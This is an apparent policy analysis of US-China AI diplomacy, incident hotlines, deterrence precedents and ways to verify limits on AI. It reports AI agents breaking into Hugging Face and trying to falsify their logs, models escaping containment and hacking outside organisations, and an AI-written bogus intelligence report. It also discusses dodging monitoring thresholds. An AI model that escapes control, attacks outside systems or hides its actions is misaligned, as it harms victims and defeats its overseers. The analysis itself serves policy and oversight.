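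In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to Donald Trump's new tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. Shortages soon followed, and in May Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets.

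The two governments cut their tariffs in May, but the dispute moved to other goods. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China and lifted the restriction after China agreed to speed up its mineral licences. At the end of September it extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list. Ten days later China announced far broader controls on rare earths, some of which applied to goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff.

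Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the blacklist extension and lowered some tariffs. China suspended the October controls and, soon afterwards, its ban on mineral exports to the United States. Each country had learned that the other could stop its factories by withholding supplies it could not quickly replace.

Neither country gave up its leverage. China kept its licensing system and its ban on sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), and the United States kept its main chip controls. Each is trying to depend less on the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips because they are trying to build their own. If each side's leverage is weakening, Tingley's findings suggest that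 each may be tempted to use it early.

### The truce in December 2026

The truce was meant to last until 10 November 2026. In September, after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced that it would run until 10 January 2027 while the two governments explored a bigger deal. Bessent said China was on course to buy the 25 million tonnes of American soybeans it had promised but was behind on other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

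On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a new rule on AI chips. Chinese companies had been getting around the ban on buying advanced chips by renting time on them in other countries. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure from the export rules. About 760 H100 chips would reach it.

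The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre later rents them to a Chinese company. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

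China said that the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that China had not removed the underlying controls (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

China's restraint may show a weakness in its threat to cut off minerals. Doing so would probably end the truce and bring back tariffs that hurt China too, so the threat is more believable against a large provocation than a small one. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*) that China should hold off on rare earths and negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team. The United States may therefore be able to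 tighten its chip controls gradually, as long as no single step seems to China to be worth a trade war.

China also has smaller ways to respond. On 30 November it announced that exports of advanced humanoid robots would require licences, months after the United States restricted foreign robots. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the move as tit-for-tat and reports that Chinese companies shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026.

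Other disputes are growing. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, over what it considers excess factory capacity. It also says China has not made rare earths as easy to buy as it promised, according to Sky News Arabia. Officials set up a Board of Trade in September to work out tariff cuts on $30 billion of each country's goods, but the first accounts of the Shenzhen summit gave no starting date for the cuts. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

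### AI talks from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to them. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. No second round followed while Biden was president.

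In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader was known to want AI to have that control, so both gave up little by agreeing. The agreement also had no means of verification, and one would be hard to devise because inspectors would need to see how each country's nuclear command works.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Two months later, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The incident gave both governments an example of AI systems attacking an outside organisation without orders from anyone.

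The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes how each side prepared for the September talks. Washington suggested that American and Chinese laboratories should police themselves and share information about cyberattacks. Chinese state television set out two conditions. The talks should separate real security threats from mere competition, and the United States should show that any rules would bind its own companies. On 8 September Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause".

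The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, wanted the governments to discuss slowing AI development and to publish their research on controlling AI. The governments announced neither. On 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

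### What the two sides say about Shenzhen

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be or when officials would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. He had said at the summit the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

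Bessent was more specific on television on 20 November, when he said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

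The Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems.

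| | In both governments' accounts | Claimed only by American officials |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | More talks on AI's risks and benefits; a channel for AI incidents | An agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should stay in control of AI, in general terms | A human in every major military operation; "joint guardrails" |

Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described. Governments often leave things out of their public accounts, and China had not publicly contradicted Bessent. But an unwritten promise is easier to deny later. It is also unclear whether Bessent's version would let a general approve a whole air campaign and leave software to pick each target, or would require an officer to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi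 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### What would count as an incident?

The incident channel has more written support, but its details are still missing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that in September it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking shortly before the Shenzhen summit whether an incident might mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Neither government is known to have answered these questions since.

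Experts interviewed by VOA described how a channel for AI warnings between the two governments might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know of. The two would then need a common threshold and technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says anything that affects nuclear command should go straight to the two leaders.

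The threshold is difficult to choose. A low one will make companies fear exposing their secrets and may bring officials more minor reports than they can handle. If it is high, the first call may come after the victim has decided that it is under attack.

The channel would be much more useful if the two governments agreed in advance on what evidence to share. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks there is an even chance that the attack was deliberate. Washington calls to say it was an accident. If it would say so either way, the call should not change Beijing's mind. Now suppose Washington also hands over records it could produce after nine in ten real accidents, but could fake after only one in ten deliberate attacks. Beijing's estimate that it was an accident should rise from 50 to 90 percent. Even such records may not be enough, because the agents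 that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify their logs.

A hotline also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Military contacts have improved since then. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and naval officers discussed safety at sea in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis forces them to use the line.

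### Confidence-building without arms control

The political scientist Lonergan, writing in the American defence magazine War on the Rocks (2026) before the Shenzhen meeting, classes the planned channel and talks as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and show each other what they are doing, so that neither starts a conflict by mistake. The September steps are not arms control because, as Lonergan points out, they would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

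Both countries still have reasons to want AI talks. AI could mislead a government about whether an attack is coming or push its officers towards escalation. Lonergan cites research in which some language models were more inclined to recommend using nuclear weapons in simulated crises. Lonergan also cites a claim that the two countries came close to war in the spring of 2026 over a bogus intelligence report written by an AI system.

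The Cold War precedents are fairly encouraging. The superpowers used their 1963 hotline to avoid misunderstandings during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents at sea, and in 1987 they set up centres in both capitals to exchange warnings. The centres began to handle cyber incidents in 2013, and in October 2016 Obama used the link between them to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. That warning also shows the limits of such channels, because Russia was interfering deliberately.

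Governments can easily abandon confidence-building measures. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Lonergan also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. But if a government that regularly shares information stops doing so, the others at least get an early sign that something has changed.

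The September agreement is a reasonable start on handling accidents, since a government whose AI has escaped its control usually wants the victim to know. It does little about deliberate cheating, because a government secretly racing to build superintelligence would have no reason to report it through the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

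### Is either government practising AI deterrence?

Neither the United States nor China has adopted AI deterrence as an interim policy. To do so, a government would have to say which AI projects it wanted to prevent, threaten to stop or penalise them, and offer to replace the threat with an agreement. Neither has publicly taken any of these steps or threatened to sabotage the other's AI work.

American officials describe the chip controls as protecting national security and keeping the United States ahead. The controls slow Chinese AI whether or not a particular project is dangerous, and Washington has not offered to lift them in return for limits on AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump's cabinet disagrees about what the controls are for. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling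 American chips to China, while Bessent has been more restrictive. According to Katten, the new rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, although Lutnick's department issued it. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the AI talks.

China's mineral controls come closer to deterrence because they discourage new American tariffs and trade restrictions. But Beijing has not tied them to AI safety, and it wants more access to American chips, which would speed up its AI development.

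The idea that the two countries already deter each other's AI projects comes from outside analysts. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that both countries are vulnerable to sabotage by the other, whatever officials say, while Goldstein and Salib recommend turning economic pressure into an offer to slow down together. Either government could have secret plans to attack the other's data centres, but those plans cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

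## What the cases share, and how AI compares

The United States and China have not yet exchanged a threat for limits on AI, so evidence on whether such an exchange would last has to come from other fields. This table compares the six older cases with the 2015 cyber accord.

| Case | Threat | Years from threat to agreement | Means of detection | Gain from membership | Was the threat withdrawn? | Outcome |
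|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Retaliation with gas | 68 (1925–1993) | Declarations and inspections, from 1997 | Rivals destroy their stocks; freer trade in chemicals | Yes, members destroyed their declared stocks | In force, though Syria broke it and many members accuse Russia |
| Strategic arms | Nuclear retaliation | 23 (1949–1972) | Satellites, later also inspections | A limit on the rival's forces | No | Last limits expired in 2026 |
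| Intermediate-range missiles | New American missiles in Europe | 8 (1979–1987) | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Removal of the rival's missiles | Yes, both sides destroyed theirs | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran | Sanctions, sabotage, air strikes | 9 (2006–2015) | Inspectors and intelligence | Relief from sanctions | Partly, for about two years | United States left in 2018; war in 2025 and 2026 |
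| Trade | American tariffs under Section 301 | 7 (1988–1995) | Published tariffs and members' complaints | Lower tariffs abroad, fewer unilateral penalties | Only by a promise, and the law stayed | No appeals court since 2019; most tariff terms survive |
| Ozone | Ban on trade with outsiders | 0 (in the 1987 treaty) | Reported data and air monitoring | Trade with members, aid for poorer ones | No, but no outsiders remain | In force, with every country a member |
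| Cyber accord | Indictments and sanctions | 1 (2014–2015) | Tracing of intrusions | No new sanctions | The United States held sanctions back | Broken by 2018, according to American officials |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The count for trade would be 21 years if it started with the original Section 301 of 1974. The count for strategic arms starts with the first Soviet nuclear test, but it would be about two years if it started when both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise attack.

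### Four routes from threat to agreement

Strategic arms agreements regulated the threat of retaliation without removing it. Limits of some kind lasted, with interruptions, from 1972 to 2026. Agreement was easier because neither side had to give up its ability to retaliate. But that ability also let either side leave at little immediate risk.

Governments traded away their threats in the INF Treaty, the Iran deal and the cyber accord. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, while the other two were in serious trouble within three. The difference is partly because both superpowers destroyed the missiles the INF Treaty banned, so neither could quickly renew its threat. The United States only suspended its sanctions on Iran and held back those on China, so it could impose either within months.

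In trade, governments put retaliation under rules, and the WTO's appeals court worked for 24 years. The arrangement depended on its strongest member accepting rulings it disagreed with, and that member eventually stopped accepting them.

The ozone treaty has the best record of the seven, and it made membership worth having for its own sake once enough other countries had joined. The chemical weapons ban has also lasted, but mainly because the countries with the largest stockpiles had stopped wanting the weapons.

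Most of the arrangements that ended did so because the United States no longer liked the terms. It left the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Iran deal, blocked the appointment of WTO judges, and turned down Russia's offer to extend the New START limits. Only the INF Treaty ended largely because of a violation, and China's missiles were a second reason, so better detection of violations would have saved few of the others.

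### What seven cases cannot settle

All seven cases were chosen because they produced an agreement, so a fair test would also include attempts that failed. Between the world wars, for example, the powers never agreed on general disarmament. France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, and Britain refused them because inspectors might discover its own weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman use this dispute to explain the failure.

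Luck also matters when there are so few cases. Only the ozone treaty clearly took the membership route, and its success would be no surprise even if that route worked only half the time.

Some of the cooperation credited to threats may be due to technology. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in strategic weapons, but eight years later they signed a similar agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. Cheap substitutes for CFCs similarly helped the ozone treaty.

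Political change is an even stronger rival explanation. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, argues that cuts in strategic weapons became relatively easy once the Soviet Union had collapsed and its ideological rivalry with the United States had ended. But political change can help even when nobody knows where it will lead. At a meeting with Ronald Reagan on 10 September 1987, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and a lost midterm election. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, thinks these doubts probably made the INF Treaty possible.

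An example with invented numbers shows how doubt could help. Suppose a deal without inspections is worth 4 to a state if its rival complies and −8 if the rival cheats. Inspections change these values to 3 and −2, because they are a burden but catch cheating early. A state that sees only a 10 percent chance of compliance should refuse both deals. At 50 percent, it should accept the deal with inspections, worth 0.5 on average, and refuse the other, worth −2. At 90 percent, it does slightly better without inspections. A new leader who raises a rival's estimate from 10 percent towards 50 can therefore make a treaty with inspections possible, even though neither side trusts the other. Observers may then credit the treaty to a threat that was already in place.

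All seven cases also involved the United States, usually as the stronger party. Only the Soviet Union could match it militarily, and the threat of nuclear retaliation between the two never went away. This makes it risky to apply lessons from Iran or the WTO to China.

### How often pressure works

Economic sanctions offer a much larger sample. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) reports that, in the best-known count, sanctions achieved their political aims in about a third of cases between 1914 and 2006. The rate rises above half when threats that worked without sanctions are included. The difference matters for deterrence because a count of imposed sanctions misses threats that succeeded early. But critics such as the political scientist Robert Pape think the true rate is much lower, since many apparent successes owed more to military pressure or to decisions the target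 had made anyway.

How often sanctions succeed varies with their aim. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, reviewed a database of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Of 455 cases that cited human rights, about 40 percent ended in full or partial success, 5 percent in a settlement and 15 percent in failure. The rest were still in place. Sanctions meant to change a specific policy failed more often than those with other non-security aims. Sanctions meant to prevent a war succeeded more often than those meant to end one, which fits Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence.

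These rates may overstate how often sanctions succeed, because the database relies on official statements about why governments lifted them, and a government that is tired of a policy may claim that it worked. Success here also means only that the target gave way, not that it was still keeping to the terms ten years later.

Nobody has a comparable success rate for arms agreements. Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, or roughly two every three years, and calls them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her broad definition includes demilitarised zones and terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and she does not count failed negotiations. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied, in which rivals mostly failed to agree, account for almost 40 percent of the world's military effort over two centuries. An AI agreement between rivals would therefore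 be unusual but not unprecedented.

### Could other states see AI cheating?

Restraint backed by punishment holds only if others would notice cheating and respond before the cheat gained more than it stood to lose. For AI, the best evidence on detection concerns hardware. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. Barnett is a researcher at MIRI, the non-profit behind the draft treaty against superintelligence. Satellites can find large data centres by their size and power supplies. Smuggled chips are harder to find, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. A country could keep most of its chips in plain view and still hide enough for a dangerous project.

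Outsiders can see much less of the progress in algorithms, which reduces the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A leading model may take 100,000 chips to train. If the trend continued and training took equally long, sixteen similar chips could train an equally capable model after about eight years at the slow rate, or a little over two at the fast one. MIRI's draft treaty would put clusters of more than sixteen H100 chips under monitoring. Any fixed limit would therefore become less useful, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips.

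The companies themselves do not always know promptly what their systems are doing. The Center for American Progress mentions internal models that escaped containment in 2026 and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

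A week is a short detection lag by the standards of arms control, but OpenAI could search its own records, and a victim had already reported the problem. A secret training run would have no victim to report it, and the people responsible would hide the evidence. The Anthropic case is weaker evidence about detection lags, because a company may discover an intrusion well before announcing it.

### How large a lead could a cheat win?

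Even a short delay in detecting a cheat is too long if the cheat can gain a decisive advantage in that time. MAIM's supporters and critics disagree over whether automated AI research would take years or only weeks to produce superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the text of MIRI's treaty, cites independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Scher and colleagues think AI systems might then produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years.

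In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argues that the race might be slowed by limited supplies of electricity, training data and advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. The industry may also need up to $9 trillion of investment over five years, and it depends on elite engineers who number only in the hundreds. Thousands of automated researchers would ease the shortage of engineers at once, but they could not quickly build a chip factory. Barnett would reply that they may not need one, because they could look for better algorithms on existing chips.

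The disagreement affects detection as well as speed. Rivals will see a large lead coming if it requires new factories and power stations, but if better algorithms are enough, they may see no sign of it until the system is finished.

No one has a good estimate of the chance that an AI breakout would succeed. Under the breakout condition, even a modest chance of lasting dominance can outweigh the value of restraint, and greater patience barely changes this. The leading state's belief about its chance of success matters as much as the true figure. Daley points out that a state expecting a durable, decisive lead has no incentive to let others monitor its work, however much the states behind it would welcome monitoring.

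No party to the seven agreements could have won a prize like that by breaking them. Iran's case comes closest, because a nuclear bomb would have permanently changed the country's position, and other states twice went to war partly to stop it from getting one.

### How many parties would have to agree?

AI looks more promising in the number of parties that would need to cooperate. Ferguson counts around five companies in the race, though there may be as few as two and are at most a dozen. Nearly all of them are in the United States and China, so those two governments could restrain most of the leading work. The ozone treaty needed at least eleven countries before it took effect.

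A pause by only the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and ChinaTalk's estimate of the Chinese lag is similar. If both countries paused without enforcing limits elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next contender to catch up within a couple of years.

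Open models shorten that time. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download and run it. Chinese companies have published many of their best models, so abilities that only the leading American companies have today may be available to everyone within months. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few. A limit on use would therefore have to reach thousands of owners of small clusters, rather than the handful of developers that a limit on training would bind.

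The companies are also parties in practice, even if only governments sign. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation. Like the gunners behind the trenches, they gain less from restraint than others do and have enough power to end it.

### What would members gain?

The ozone treaty lasted because countries were better off inside it than outside, and access to chips could in principle give countries a similar reason to join an AI agreement. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, so a group of countries that controlled them could refuse to sell to outsiders. Scher and colleagues also propose giving members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

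American policy is eroding this advantage. Iacoviello sees little expectation that the United States will lift its limits on advanced chip-making technology for China, whatever China does. China therefore has a strong reason to make its own chips. Each factory that succeeds weakens the threat to withhold chips from China and adds another site that inspectors would have to monitor.

The ozone comparison also fails because members of an AI agreement would give up something more valuable. CFCs had replacements, but nobody can offer a safe substitute for superintelligence to a government that thinks it would bring dominance. Such a government would give it up only if it feared the technology, or a rival's success, more than it wanted its own success.

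### Four ways to check a limit

Chip tracking would begin at the factories, because it is much easier to record new chips as they leave a few plants than to find chips already sold. For existing chips, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records and compulsory reports with intelligence work, and look for unexplained electricity use. Future chips could help prove their location. A trusted server would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. Barnett wants new chips to stop working if they cannot confirm their location.

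Governments could start keeping records now, but location checks would have to wait for new hardware. Tracking reveals to rivals where a country's computing power is. This matters little for commercial data centres, whose locations are mostly public, but a lot for military sites. Even a government with no secret cluster on a military base has to convince others of that.

Workload checks would need to show inspectors whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, preferably without revealing any of the code. Daley describes hardware that could use cryptography to confirm how a company had used its chips without disclosing the training process. But Barnett says such mechanisms have to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before they could withstand tampering by a state. Developers could also try to avoid monitoring by spreading one large training run over many clusters,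 each too small to require it.

If governments did not trust the devices, they could show each other everything that ran on their chips, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Or they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that no power was reaching them. Switching them off would reveal almost nothing, but it would end the services the chips provide.

Inspection needs the least new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff in laboratories and data centres, question them, and examine the equipment by hand. It argues that unapproved training runs would then be extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible for sites that inspectors can enter, but the proposal does little about sites they don't know of, which is where routine inspection failed in Syria.

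Inspectors would also see the most. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral third party that reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides have to trust it. The United States reportedly used the UN inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence. Civilian company sites away from military secrets are much easier to open to inspectors. Under the 2015 Iran deal, inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement might have the same gap, with inspectors in commercial data centres but not in military ones.

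Whistleblowers and interviews would matter most for monitoring research, which can make limits on computing power obsolete while using little of it. Few people can advance the most capable systems, so others might notice if several of these researchers disappeared into a secret project. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and governments could protect those who report violations. These methods require new laws more than new devices, but they would probably work much better in the United States than in China, where reporting the state to foreigners is dangerous. Interviewers would also learn what the researchers know. If AI systems took over the research, there would be fewer researchers to interview.

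Daley warns that progress on one of these problems can worsen another. Better analysis of inspection data catches more cheating but also lets a rival infer more secrets. Limiting what inspectors see leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents at home can use to demand more access.

American inspectors could watch Soviet crews destroy a missile, but a company that deletes an AI model cannot prove that it kept no copy. Ordinary training leaves copies of the model's weights on many chips and saves more along the way. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. An agreement could therefore prevent the training of a dangerous model much more reliably than it could eliminate an existing one.

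### What waiting may cost

The case for interim deterrence depends on governments being able to use the time it provides. Barnett argues that some ways of restraining AI are disappearing in the meantime, and sorts the possible losses by how easily governments could reverse them.

| Reversibility | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reversible | States refuse verification; companies have too much influence; nobody is willing to enforce limits |
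| Difficult to reverse | Untracked chips spread; more countries make chips; training works across scattered clusters; society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms improve; someone develops or releases a dangerous model |

The reversible losses are mostly political, while the nearly permanent ones are technical. This is a problem for a strategy based on threats, which may persuade a government to accept inspectors but cannot make researchers forget an efficient algorithm. MAIM would deter fully automated research but allow ordinary development, so algorithms would keep improving even if it worked perfectly.

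Delay could make the detection condition harder to meet by giving inspectors more places to search and developers more to gain from each month of concealment. If improved algorithms also let a small hidden group of chips produce a decisive system, a breakout would be more likely to succeed. Restraint that was feasible at the start of the interim might then be impossible by the end, even though nobody had broken a promise.

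Waiting also has benefits, because monitoring devices may mature and a frightening incident may create political will that does not exist today. Barnett also admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He takes this as a reason to act early, but the same argument would apply in any year, so it is not evidence that the window is closing now. His evidence that it is closing is the spread of chips and the continuing publication of research on training across scattered clusters.

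The steps he recommends first would not limit AI development. Governments would record where chips are, pay for better monitoring devices, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. Without these records, governments entering a later agreement would first have to search for hardware that had already been sold, some of it by smugglers.
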